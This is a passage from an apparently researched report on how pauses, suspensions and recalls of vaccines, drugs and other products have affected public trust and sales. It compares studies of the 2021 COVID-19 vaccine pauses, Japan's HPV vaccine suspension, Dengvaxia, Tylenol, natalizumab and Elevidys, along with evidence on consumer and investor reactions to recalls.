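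The most favourable result came from the de Beaumont Foundation's *Poll*, in which 40% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed on 15 and 16 April said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier. The White House cited this poll and one other in support of Zients. But a month earlier many Americans were not yet eligible, and vaccination was spreading quickly among their friends and relatives, so this poll cannot show what effect the pause had either, even if the answers were accurate.

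### Europe, where the studies disagree

In Europe, some researchers found a clear fall in willingness to get vaccinated and others found none. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, questioned people in the Netherlands shortly before the country suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine and again afterwards, and found no fall. Comerford, Olivarius and colleagues, in *Did Negative News Regarding the Oxford AstraZeneca Vaccine end in Vaccine Hesitancy?*, did the same around the peak of the news in the United Kingdom, which never suspended the vaccine, and also found no fall.

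The results below all concern COVID-19 vaccines in general.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | Five suspending countries, 10 March against 11–16 March | Acceptance down 11 points |
| Agosti and colleagues | 17 suspending countries against 11 others, before and after 16 March | Hesitancy up 6.8 points |
| Comerford and colleagues | United Kingdom, 12–15 March against 17 March | Intention to get vaccinated 83%, then 86% (no significant change) |
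| de Vries and colleagues | Netherlands, before and after the suspension | No significant change in intentions |
| Sønderskov and colleagues | Denmark, February against 15–25 March | Willingness 89.3%, then 89.2% |
| Jain and Lorgelly | 19 pausing countries against nine others, until early May | First doses down 0.52 points (no significant change) |

Agosti and colleagues found that the share of people hesitant about vaccination rose by 6.8 percentage points more in countries that suspended a vaccine than elsewhere (reported as 0.068; 95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.5 points). They counted people as hesitant if they were unvaccinated and "rather unlikely" or "very unlikely" to take a vaccine. They call the effect modest, but it is not small given that 22.8% of the whole sample was hesitant. After they adjusted for respondents' trust in institutions and experience of COVID-19, the estimate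 was 5.3 points. That adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because the suspension could itself have reduced trust.

The study's main weakness is its sample. Eurofound, the EU agency that ran the survey, recruited people through Facebook advertisements and let them share the link with friends. The people who answered in late March may have differed from those who answered in February, and this would bias the result if the difference was larger in countries that paused a vaccine.

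Petersen and colleagues surveyed people every day, using samples that matched each country's population by age, sex and region. Their baseline is weak because they interviewed only about 500 people per country over the week and took the "before" figure from a single day, which left roughly 70 people in each country. They used a single day because acceptance had been rising in almost every country since December. With a baseline from February, they would have missed a fall that only cancelled out a month of gains.

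They make this criticism of Sønderskov and colleagues, who compared February with late March. Acceptance in Denmark could have risen in early March, then fallen back to where it began when the suspension came. The study's second round also took ten days, during which people may already have recovered from the first shock.

The form of the question mattered too. Petersen and colleagues asked how far people agreed that they would follow official advice to get vaccinated, and counted only those who agreed "completely" or "somewhat". A person who moved from "somewhat agree" to "neither" therefore no longer counted as willing. Another Danish survey with daily data asked for a yes or no answer and showed no drop. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the suspension made people less certain without making them refuse, in which case both Danish results could be right.

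Uptake is harder to change than intentions. Jain and Lorgelly estimated that pausing AstraZeneca's vaccine reduced the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine by 0.52 percentage points (p = 0.86) and the share with both doses by 1.49 points (p = 0.39). First doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine rose by 0.56 points relative to countries that did not pause (p = 0.56). None of these estimates was statistically significant, and removing the 12 countries that later restricted the vaccine by age did not change the conclusions.

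The study is good evidence that vaccination did not collapse, but it does little to rule out a moderate decline. Its estimate of −0.52, with a p-value of 0.86, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +5 points. That range includes no effect, but also a fall about as large as the rise in hesitancy that Agosti and colleagues reported.

Doses were also scarce in the spring of 2021. When people are queuing for a vaccine, a dose that one person refuses goes to the next, and the total number of vaccinations stays the same. Refusals reduce uptake only once supply exceeds demand. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for the number of doses each country received, but this does not solve the problem, because a country with a long queue would use up its supply whether or not some people dropped out.

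Deiana and colleagues found that AstraZeneca vaccinations in Italy fell by more than half relative to the expected trend, while Jain and Lorgelly found no effect on the same brand across Europe. The results differ because Deiana and colleagues compared AstraZeneca with Pfizer within Italy, which paused, whereas Jain and Lorgelly compared countries that paused with countries that did not. If the scare put people off AstraZeneca everywhere, only the first comparison would show it. Jain and Lorgelly did observe that use of the vaccine grew slowly in both groups of countries.

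### What happened when the vaccines returned

The strongest evidence that ending a pause can restore confidence comes from Albanese and colleagues' survey in and around Luxembourg. They estimated that the share of people willing to get vaccinated rose from 34% just before the EMA's press conference to 83% just after it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 14 to 93 points, so the data support a recovery but leave its size very uncertain. A recovery of almost 50 points would also require an earlier fall several times larger than the 11-point fall that Petersen and colleagues found.

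Most of the recovery seems to have happened among people who had turned firmly against vaccination. After the announcement, the share who answered with a definite "no" dropped sharply, but the share who would "absolutely" get vaccinated did not clearly rise. People had moved from refusal to "probably", and later bad news might have reversed that shift.

Albanese and colleagues also cite vaccinations in Luxembourg as support for their finding, because AstraZeneca injections there stalled until the third week of March and then increased steeply. But Luxembourg had suspended the vaccine that month, so injections would have stopped and restarted even if nobody's opinion had changed. The figures for the end of the period are more useful. By then Luxembourg had used about the same proportion of its AstraZeneca doses as of its other vaccines, whatever people there thought of the brand.

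Elsewhere the brands recovered more slowly, or did not recover during the period studied. Italy's shortfall of AstraZeneca doses was at least as large two weeks after the vaccine's return as in the first days. In the United States, KFF (2021) found no significant difference in views of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's safety before and after the agencies lifted the pause. Across the survey period, 46% of adults were confident that the vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for both Pfizer and Moderna. KFF stopped interviewing on 29 April, only six days after the restart, so its survey could not have detected a slower recovery.

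Petersen and colleagues saw signs in April that general willingness to be vaccinated was recovering, about a month after the suspensions. In the United States, the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant stopped growing after the pause ended. Salmon and colleagues suggest that the end of the pause may have reassured people, but they could not separate its effect from that of other changes at the same time.

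A possible reason for the difference is that regulators ultimately concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks but also confirmed a possible link to rare clots. People choosing between vaccines could accept both conclusions and still prefer another brand, while people deciding whether to get vaccinated at all had learned that the authorities were looking for problems and had found a very rare one.

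### News of the clots and the decision to stop

People can still hear about a vaccine's side effects if a government keeps using it. The effect of a pause is therefore the difference between confidence after both the news and the pause and what confidence would have been after the news alone. Few of the studies can isolate that difference.

In Italy, Deiana and colleagues found no significant fall in AstraZeneca vaccinations after the first reports of clots but before the official action. They conclude that people began to reconsider only when the health authorities expressed doubts. But that period was very short, and people with appointments may not have had time to react.

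Governments in Germany, France, Italy and Sweden acted a few days after the first Nordic suspensions, so Petersen and colleagues could separate the effect of suspensions abroad from that of suspensions at home. They found that acceptance fell first in response to the suspensions abroad, then by a further 7 points once people's own government had stopped the vaccine (p = 0.044).

Petersen and colleagues found no fall in confidence in Hungary, the United Kingdom or the United States, none of which suspended the vaccine. The United Kingdom is a better comparison than the United States, which had never authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine, because it used the vaccine more than any other. British people noticed the story. Online searches that combined "vaccine" and "safe" tripled between 12 and 15 March, according to Comerford and colleagues, and the suspensions were on most front pages the next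 day. Intentions to get vaccinated still didn't fall. The sample was small and came from an online recruitment site, but the estimates would be hard to reconcile with a fall of more than two or three points.

In a YouGov poll taken within days of the suspensions, 77% of British respondents thought the AstraZeneca vaccine was safe. In France, Germany, Spain and Italy, more people thought it unsafe than safe. The United Kingdom's decision not to pause the vaccine could explain the British result, but the British also already had more reason to be confident. About 23 million people there had received a vaccine, so almost everyone knew somebody who had had one without serious harm. The data can't separate the effect of this experience from the effect of not pausing.

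Prior trust also seems to have affected how people interpreted a pause. Among unvaccinated Americans who distrusted the CDC, 63.8% said the Johnson & Johnson pause made them less willing to take a different COVID-19 vaccine. Among those who trusted the CDC, 22.4% said so, and 44.4% said it made them more willing. Some of this contrast must come from response substitution, in which respondents used the question to express existing opposition to vaccination, since such opposition was more common among people who distrusted the CDC. The contrast still fits Slovic's account of how distrust sustains itself. Sønderskov and colleagues warn that other countries may not be able to count on the calm reaction seen in Denmark, where trust in institutions is among the highest in the world.

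### Places with no other vaccine

Other vaccines made it much easier for people to avoid the paused brand and still get vaccinated. During Denmark's suspension, a third of Danes would have refused AstraZeneca's vaccine, but only 7% would have refused every COVID-19 vaccine, according to The Independent's *Third of all Danes would refuse AstraZeneca vaccine*. In the United States, demand for Pfizer and Moderna held steady or rose slightly as demand for Johnson & Johnson fell.

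Even there, the other vaccines were not perfect substitutes, because the Johnson & Johnson vaccine needed only one dose. Before the pause, KFF found, it had appealed to many people who wanted to "wait and see". In the April poll, 45% of that group said they would be more likely to get vaccinated if they needed only one dose. But only 28% of the group were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, a lower share than for any other brand.

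South Africa had no substitute for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine when it followed the United States in pausing it. It had turned to that vaccine for its frontline health workers after deciding in February 2021 not to use AstraZeneca's, because of doubts about how well AstraZeneca's worked against the local variant. According to PLOS Blogs, the pause delayed the whole vaccination programme by two weeks, just as a major wave of infections was beginning. The country needed well over 70 million doses to vaccinate all its adults. By the end of June it had received only 1.4 million of the 12 million it expected from Covax, the international scheme for sharing vaccines.

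The South African pause therefore left people less protected, whatever it did to public opinion. Nobody seems to have published a study of how it affected confidence there. It could have done more damage than in Europe, because people who lost faith in the one available vaccine had no alternative, or less, because those who wanted protection had to accept that vaccine. In the American survey, 14.1% of unvaccinated respondents preferred Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but 31.3% would have taken it if it were the only one available. This is only weak evidence about South African health workers, who faced a real choice rather than a hypothetical one.

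### Trust in regulators and manufacturers

Almost all of this research is about vaccines rather than the organisations behind them. The review in PLOS Blogs covered 12 studies of the 2021 pauses and found too little research on trust in regulators to say what happened to it.

De Vries and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect directly. Dutch respondents' trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell slightly, by 0.2 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.3), between the surveys before and after the suspension. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change, so a study that measured only intentions would have missed the fall in trust. The study had no comparison country, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from the suspension and how much from the news of the clots or the general course of the campaign.

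Agosti and colleagues asked survey respondents about their trust in national governments, the EU, health care systems and drug companies. Trust in all four fell during the early weeks of vaccination, but the paper is inconsistent about the timing. According to the results section, trust was lowest a few days before the main wave of suspensions, then stayed flat or rose slightly. The discussion section instead describes a stronger decline in trust in governments and drug companies after the suspensions. Agosti and colleagues also did not compare changes in trust between countries that suspended the vaccine and countries that did not, although they had the data to do so.

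US surveys suggest that many people approved of how the authorities acted. In the Axios/Ipsos poll, 91% of respondents had heard of the Johnson & Johnson pause, and 88% of those called it a responsible decision. In Salmon and colleagues' survey, 33.9% of respondents said, after reading about the pause, that it had increased their trust in the vaccine safety monitoring system, and 40.1% said it had made no difference. The answers again depended heavily on trust in the CDC. Among respondents who trusted the CDC, 46.6% reported more trust in the monitoring system and 13.3% reported less, compared with 19.1% and 51.6% among those who did not trust it.

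Large majorities thought the pause was responsible, but the share who considered the vaccine safe fell by 15 points in the same month. One would expect this pattern from the worked example in the previous section. The two answers are informative together, although approving of a decision is not the same as trusting whoever made it.

Evidence about trust in the manufacturers is even thinner. Agosti and colleagues asked about drug companies in general, and none of the studies tracked trust in AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson. Public authorities, not the manufacturers, decided on the pauses these researchers studied, so even better surveys would have shown only how people react when a government or regulator stops a company's product, not how they react when a company stops its own.

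## When has stopping a vaccine or drug done lasting damage, and when has trust recovered?

Trust has recovered best when people could see what had changed before a product came back. The painkiller Tylenol and the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab both regained their markets after their own makers withdrew them. These cases therefore offer some evidence about companies, unlike the 2021 vaccine pauses. The damage lasted longest in Japan, where the government stopped recommending a cancer-preventing vaccine for almost nine years, and in the Philippines, where a dispute over a dengue vaccine became political.

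### Japan's HPV vaccine

The HPV vaccine protects against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. Japan began subsidising the vaccine in 2010 and added it to the national programme in April 2013. By then newspapers were reporting on girls who had pain or trouble walking after vaccination, and a campaign group for alleged victims had formed. In May a government committee examined the cases and found no sign that the vaccine was to blame. In June the government suspended its "proactive recommendation" anyway (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*). Girls could still get the vaccine free, but the government no longer urged them to.

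Uptake of the HPV vaccine in Japan collapsed. In *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan*, Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2024) used national records to calculate coverage by year of birth. Of the women born between 1994 and 1999, 72% had received at least one dose. The figure was 4.6% for those born between 2000 and 2003, and 0.84% for those born in 2002 alone.

The government had called the suspension temporary and came close to ending it in December 2013, after the committee classified the girls' symptoms as unrelated to the vaccine. But headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head" and pressure from the campaign group kept the suspension in place. This happened repeatedly over the following years, as each finding in the vaccine's favour set off another public argument.

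Uptake began to recover before the suspension ended. From 2020 the health ministry asked local governments to send information about the vaccine to each eligible girl. The share of girls who got a first dose in tenth grade, the last year of eligibility, rose from 1.2% in the 2019 fiscal year to 9.2% in 2020 and 20.3% in 2021. The ministry didn't resume its recommendation until April 2022, but it announced the decision in November 2021, and the announcement may explain part of the 2021 increase. Yagi and colleagues calculated that coverage would level off at about 43% if girls kept getting vaccinated at the 2022 rate.

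The suspension cannot have caused all of the drop in uptake, because scares also reduced uptake in countries that had no suspension. The table uses coverage figures from Ellingson and colleagues.

| Country | Official suspension | Before the scare | Lowest | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | No | About 95% | 47% | 89% |
| Ireland | No | Over 85% | 55% | 73% |
| Colombia | No | Over 90% | 6% | 60% |
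| Japan | Yes | 70–80% | 0% | 39% |

Colombia's fall was almost as deep as Japan's. The countries differed more in how long their authorities took to respond. Colombia began its response in 2015, and Denmark and Ireland started national campaigns for the vaccine in 2017, but Japan waited until 2022. Japan's ministry could hardly campaign for the vaccine while its own recommendation was suspended. Japan's figure for 2024 is also low partly because its recovery had been under way for only two years.

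Even a full recovery of trust would come too late for some of the girls who missed the vaccine. Japan offered a catch-up programme to women born between 1997 and 2007, but modelling studies cited by Ellingson and colleagues estimate that the drop in coverage will cause about 5,000 extra deaths from cervical cancer.

### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine from the French company Sanofi Pasteur. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make a later dengue infection more severe in children who had not had dengue before vaccination. The government suspended vaccination the next month and banned Dengvaxia in February 2019 (Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues, 2022, *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*).

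This hazard was real, unlike the alleged side effects in Japan, but only for a minority of vaccinated children. According to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, more than 830,000 children had received the vaccine, and an estimated 80–85% of children in the target group had already had dengue. That leaves roughly 125,000 to 165,000 vaccinated children at increased risk. Many parents would not have known whether their child was one of them, and nobody could undo the vaccination.

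*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared surveys from 2015 and 2018 with questions about vaccines in general, not Dengvaxia.

| Share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

This drop is much larger than any spillover researchers found after the 2021 pauses. But the measure probably exaggerates the drop, because it counts anyone who moved from "strongly agree" to a milder form of agreement as a loss. The comparison also has no control group, and confidence was falling in some other countries over the same period.

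A later analysis suggests that part of the loss was temporary. In *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues (2020) used a statistical model to combine 290 surveys from 149 countries. They estimated that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe was 23 points lower in December 2019 than in November 2015 (95% interval 6 to 40 points). Belief that vaccines are important had recovered substantially since early 2018, while belief in their safety and effectiveness had recovered somewhat less. The Philippines fell from the world's top ten for vaccine confidence in 2015 to no higher than 70th by 2019.

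The suspension was only one of several possible causes. The government that introduced Dengvaxia had lost power in 2016, and some officials under its successor claimed that children had died because of the earlier government's corruption. The Public Attorney's Office investigated one death with a televised autopsy. Reñosa and colleagues interviewed 19 policymakers, who said that doctors in the health department often couldn't answer the public's questions because of legal investigations. Education officials said that some parents blamed their children's teachers, since the vaccines were given through schools.

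Other countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by updating their guidelines and labels, according to LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*. Larson called the announcement "a spark that fuelled the flames of underlying political ferment". The different response in other countries supports that view, but it doesn't show how much the suspension itself added to the loss of trust. *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities* (Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini, 2018) reports on focus groups held in Quezon City a month after the suspension. Parents there regretted the vaccination and had lost trust in public institutions, but they had heard about the news, the accusations and the suspension together, so the effect of the suspension can't be separated from the rest.

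### Short pauses with long effects

A pause can also do damage without any loss of trust if it disrupts a routine that people then fail to restart. On 8 July 1999, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service advised delaying the first dose of hepatitis B vaccine, usually given at birth, until babies were two to six months old. They were concerned about thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. Some children's total mercury exposure from vaccines exceeded one of three federal safety guidelines, though little was known about whether this was harmful.

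The advice applied only to babies whose mothers had tested negative for hepatitis B. The CDC explained that babies whose mothers were infected or untested should still get the vaccine within 12 hours of birth. By mid-September a thimerosal-free vaccine was available, and the Public Health Service asked hospitals to return to their earlier practice.

The delay lasted about ten weeks, but *Hepatitis B Virus*, a 2026 review, reports that coverage among babies of untested mothers fell from 53% to 7%, even though the advice never applied to them. The CDC found that hospitals had misapplied the advice and were slow to reverse it, and it reported the death of an unvaccinated infant. *Variation in hepatitis B immunization coverage rates associated with provider practices* suggests that the rapid reversal may also have disrupted vaccination. These figures measure what hospitals did, and parents may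 have had no opinion on the matter.

In 1975, Japan suspended its vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough when two children died shortly after receiving it. According to *The impact of a vaccine scare on parental views*, vaccination resumed that April with the first dose postponed until the age of two, and whooping cough cases later rose to more than 13,000. The later starting age would have left infants exposed even if their parents had fully trusted the vaccine.

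The lasting effect of Western Australia's 2010 suspension of flu vaccination for young children is harder to judge. The state suspended it because of a marked increase in febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever) among under-fives who had received a vaccine made by the Australian company CSL. Extensive investigations at first failed to find the cause (Li-Kim-Moy and Booy, 2015, *The manufacturing process should remain the focus for severe febrile reactions*). In 2018 only 25.6% of Australian under-fives had a flu vaccination, according to *Disparities in parental awareness of children's seasonal influenza vaccination recommendations*. But earlier estimates for Australian children of all ages were 14–23%, so low uptake in 2018 is not good evidence of lasting damage.

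### Tylenol and natalizumab

In autumn 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had poisoned. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, withdrew Tylenol from shops across the United States at a cost of $100 million. The company's chief executive took six days to decide on the withdrawal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010).

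Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) reports that Tylenol's market share fell from 37% to 7% after the poisonings and was back at 30% a year later. These often-repeated figures come from the business press, not from a study. Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982) put the share before the poisonings at 35%. The size of the fall depends on the measure used, as retail orders for the capsules dropped by 25% in the first two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*.

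Two things made Tylenol's recovery easier. The poisoner was an outsider, so customers had little reason to think that Johnson & Johnson was careless or dishonest. Forty-three days after the first deaths, the company also presented packaging with three tamper-resistant seals that buyers could check themselves. The seals did not prevent another poisoning in 1986.

*The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (2009) found that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Shares in other drug companies held up during the incident and fell later, when regulators were preparing strict new packaging rules. Rivals' shares therefore seem to have fallen because investors expected the rules to be costly, not because of a general loss of trust in painkillers.

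Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a harder test because the drug itself caused the harm. American regulators approved it in 2004. Three patients then developed a rare brain infection called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), and two died. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug in February 2005, four months after approval, according to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*. Researchers then reviewed all the patients who had taken it in clinical trials, and it returned in mid-2006.

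Natalizumab returned to the market with a warning on the label and a compulsory programme, TOUCH, that enrolled every prescriber and patient. Researchers later found ways to estimate each patient's risk of the brain infection PML. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* puts that risk at below 0.1 per 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and at up to 23 per 1,000 for those with all three known risk factors.

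The hazard did not go away. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* counts 42 cases of PML by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015, or 3.96 per 1,000 patients. The 2015 figures imply that about 143,000 patients had taken the drug, a great many of them knowing it could cause a fatal brain infection. Their illness was serious, the drug worked well against it, and their doctors could tell many of them that their own risk was far below the average.

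No survey tracked trust in Biogen, so this evidence is only about use of the drug. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* calls the drug a great success since its return but faults the monitoring, because some doctors did not test for the antibodies and the programme did not require them to report the results.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), it costs $3.2 million a dose and brought its American manufacturer, Sarepta, $821 million in 2024, almost half of the company's product revenue. In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment.

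In June 2025, Sarepta stopped commercial shipments of its gene therapy Elevidys for patients who could not walk (Sarepta, 2025). In July, it at first resisted an FDA request to stop all shipments. In November, the FDA added its most serious type of warning to the label and restricted the therapy to patients aged four and over who can still walk (AABB, *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta's DMD Gene Therapy*, 2025). The FDA also required a further safety study (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS*, 2025).

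BioCentury's *FDA's label changes to Sarepta's Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025) says the new restrictions dealt with concerns that some physicians had raised from the start, since patients who can't walk are less likely to benefit. For those doctors, the deaths would have confirmed an existing doubt about the company and the regulator that approved the therapy.

Elevidys was still on sale in 2026, but Sarepta's second-quarter revenue fell to $401 million from $611 million a year earlier (Sarepta, 2026). The company attributed the fall mainly to lower sales of Elevidys under the narrower label. Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that by July the company had lost most of its market value over two years and had appointed a new chief executive.

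We can't tell from these numbers whether Sarepta suffered because it resisted the FDA, or whether Biogen recovered because it withdrew natalizumab at once. The FDA had removed a whole group of patients from the market for Elevidys, so sales would have fallen even if families trusted Sarepta as much as before. Investors were also worried about new competitors. And natalizumab had years to recover, while Elevidys had had its new label for less than a year.

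### Which explanations fit?

The table sets out the cases whose outcome is reasonably clear, with Elevidys for comparison.

| Product | Time stopped | Was the hazard real? | Visible fix? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine, Japan | Almost 9 years | No link found | No | Coverage near zero, then 39% by 2024 |
| Dengvaxia, Philippines | Never returned | Yes, for a minority | No | Confidence in all vaccines fell, then partly recovered |
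| Hepatitis B birth dose, US | About 10 weeks | Not shown | Yes | Hospitals were slow to resume |
| Tylenol | Weeks | Yes | Yes | Most of its market share returned within a year |
| Natalizumab | About 16 months | Yes | Partly | Wide use despite further cases |
| Elevidys, for patients who can't walk | Since June 2025 | Yes | No | Lower sales and share price |

The length of a pause explains only part of the difference. A ten-week pause disrupted hepatitis B vaccination, while natalizumab recovered after 16 months. Length probably did matter in Japan, where earlier research cited by Yagi and colleagues found that public concern grew as the suspension went on. The lack of a stated end may also help explain the damage there. Histories of natalizumab don't mention a promised return date either, but Biogen had a task it could finish, checking the patients who had already taken the drug. Japan's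 committee finished its checks within months, but the suspension continued.

The amount of harm a product has done is a poor guide to whether trust in it will recover. People died from poisoned Tylenol and from natalizumab, and both products recovered, whereas investigators never linked the HPV vaccine to the symptoms that ruined its reputation in Japan. One reason may be that a company can fix or monitor a real hazard once it knows the cause. The authorities in Japan had no such hazard to fix, so they could only tell people that the vaccine was safe.

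Late disclosure could explain the loss of trust after Dengvaxia, because Sanofi issued its warning after more than 830,000 children had received the vaccine. That explanation does not fit Japan, where officials acted within about three months of the first prominent newspaper story. None of these cases clearly tests the effect of deliberate concealment, and the driverless-taxi company Cruise is a better example of that.

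Both cases where public confidence collapsed involved political conflict. In Japan, politicians backed the campaign group, and in the Philippines, rival governments blamed each other. But conflict may be a result of lost trust as well as a cause, and it does not explain the hepatitis B case, where the problem was hospital routines.

A visible fix best explains when trust recovered, with two exceptions. The thimerosal-free hepatitis B vaccine was a complete fix, but hospitals still took time to resume vaccinating at birth. Denmark recovered almost fully from its HPV vaccine scare without changing the vaccine, after a campaign using facts about cervical cancer and the stories of women who had had it. A warning label also seems to be a weaker remedy than a seal or a test. The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine returned with a warning in 2021, and confidence in it did not recover in the following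 days. Natalizumab patients could find out their own risk, and they had more to lose by refusing treatment.

### A biased sample

All of these cases are well known because they went dramatically wrong or dramatically right. Business schools and the US Department of Defense teach the Tylenol case as a model response. Researchers add to this selection bias when they choose cases by their outcome. Ellingson and colleagues left out the United Kingdom, which also had an HPV scare, because its vaccination programme had suffered no disruption. That makes sense in a study of how countries recover, but it excludes evidence on why some scares do no damage.

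Suppose that 100 products are paused and 30 of the pauses lead to political conflict. Three of those 30 do lasting damage, as does one of the other 70. Conflict then raises the risk of lasting damage from about 1% to 10%, but 27 of the 30 pauses with conflict still do none. A researcher who studies only the four damaging pauses will find conflict in three of them and may conclude that conflict is usually disastrous. To calculate the risks, the researcher must also count the 96 forgotten pauses that did no lasting damage.

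## What do recalls and groundings of cars, aircraft and driverless taxis show?

Recalls are so common that researchers can study hundreds of them, including forgotten ones, which avoids much of the selection problem in the vaccine and drug cases. Consumers give a company some credit for recalling a product voluntarily, but they don't think the product is safer as a result. Investors often punish the same decision, at least at first. When regulators ground an aircraft, many people say they will avoid it afterwards, but few seem to. With driverless cars, the accident, the pause and the bad news about the company have usually come too close together to separate their effects.

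### How consumers judge a recall

Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994), in *The Hidden Crisis in Product-harm Crisis Management*, gave 384 American consumers a short account of either a hair-drier that caused electric shocks or an apple juice with synthetic ingredients, some of them possibly poisonous. The cases were real but the company names were invented. The accounts varied in whether the company had a good or poor reputation, whether the press and regulators reacted well or badly to its conduct, and how it responded. The company denied responsibility, recalled the product under orders, recalled it voluntarily, or made a "super-effort", such as a widely advertised recall with free samples of other products.

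Participants then rated how dangerous the product was and said whether the episode would put them off the company's other products. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores being better for the company.

| Company's response | Perceived safety of the juice | Willingness to buy the hair-drier maker's other products |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 2.96 | 2.35 |
| Forced recall | 2.46 | 2.48 |
| Voluntary recall | 2.96 | 2.67 |
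| Super-effort | 2.73 | 3.06 |

People thought the juice most dangerous when an agency had forced the recall. They thought it less dangerous when the company recalled it voluntarily, but no less dangerous than when the company issued a denial. The company's response made no significant difference to how dangerous people thought the hair-drier was.

Companies gained little credit for acting voluntarily. The differences in the last column were significant only at the 10% level, and there was almost no difference for the juice maker. Reputation mattered more, with the hair-drier maker's other products averaging 2.9 if the company had a good name and 2.3 if it had a poor one. Respondents also had to say how the recall would change their purchases, so their answers may reflect the response substitution that Graham and Coppock described.

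Consumers in this experiment knew about the defect whatever the company did. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how to respond to a public scandal, but not of a pause that first reveals the problem. A company considering such a pause has to weigh the credit it would get for acting against the harm from revealing the problem.

*On achieving exoneration after a product safety industrial crisis* (Siomkos, 1999) found that consumers held a company least responsible for the harm if it had recalled the product voluntarily and outsiders had reacted favourably.

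Sales data suggest that a recall can also do more harm when a car has a good reputation. Liu and Shankar (2015), in *The Dynamic Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Preference and Advertising Effectiveness*, analysed 359 American car recalls across 35 brands between 1997 and 2002. Buyers reacted more strongly when a recall got more media attention, when it involved more severe harm, and when they had thought highly of the car's quality. This last result seems to contradict the hair-drier experiment, but that experiment described a well-regarded company, whereas Liu and Shankar looked at beliefs about the car. A defect is more surprising in a car that people thought was excellent, so it gives them more reason to change their minds.

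### Why investors can read the same recall differently

To measure investors' reactions, researchers use an event study. They take the return on a company's shares around an announcement and subtract the return they would have expected without it:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

If a share normally gains 0.05% a day and falls 1.45% on the day of a recall, the abnormal return is −1.5%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $150 million.

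The classic study, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), found that shareholders lost far more than the recall itself cost, and that shareholders of competing firms lost money too. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) puts the loss in major car recalls at nearly seven times the direct cost, although some later papers give a figure of twelve times. The excess includes any lawsuits and lost sales that investors expect, as well as damage to the company's reputation, although economists often attribute it all to reputation.

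Marcus and Bromiley repeated the analysis of car recalls with slightly different data and methods. They found a similar loss over the two days around a recall, but almost none after ten days. Most of the effect came from two short periods in the 1970s and from Chrysler, which was then at risk of bankruptcy. Ten days of ordinary price movements can easily hide a permanent loss of 1%, so the result doesn't prove that shareholders recovered their money, but it does make the multiple of seven look unreliable.

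Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) compared proactive and passive recall strategies in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, an event study of American consumer-product recalls from 1996 to 2007. Share prices fell further after proactive recalls, whatever the type of firm or product. Chen and colleagues suggest that investors saw a proactive recall as a sign that the company expected heavy losses and had no choice.

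A made-up example shows how a sensible recall can lower a company's share price. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of a defect that would cost the company $500 million, so they expect a loss of $100 million. The company's engineers know the chance is 50%, which makes the expected loss $250 million. A recall costs $30 million and halves the damage if the defect is real.

| | Expected cost to the company |
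|---|---|
| What investors believe before the recall | $100 million |
| True figure without a recall | $250 million |
| True figure with a recall | $30 million + $125 million = $155 million |

The recall saves the company $95 million, but its market value falls by $55 million on the announcement because investors learn about the defect and the remedy at the same time. Customers also learn about both, but they aren't calculating the company's costs. By spending money to protect them, the company gives them a reason to trust it, even though the product now worries them more.

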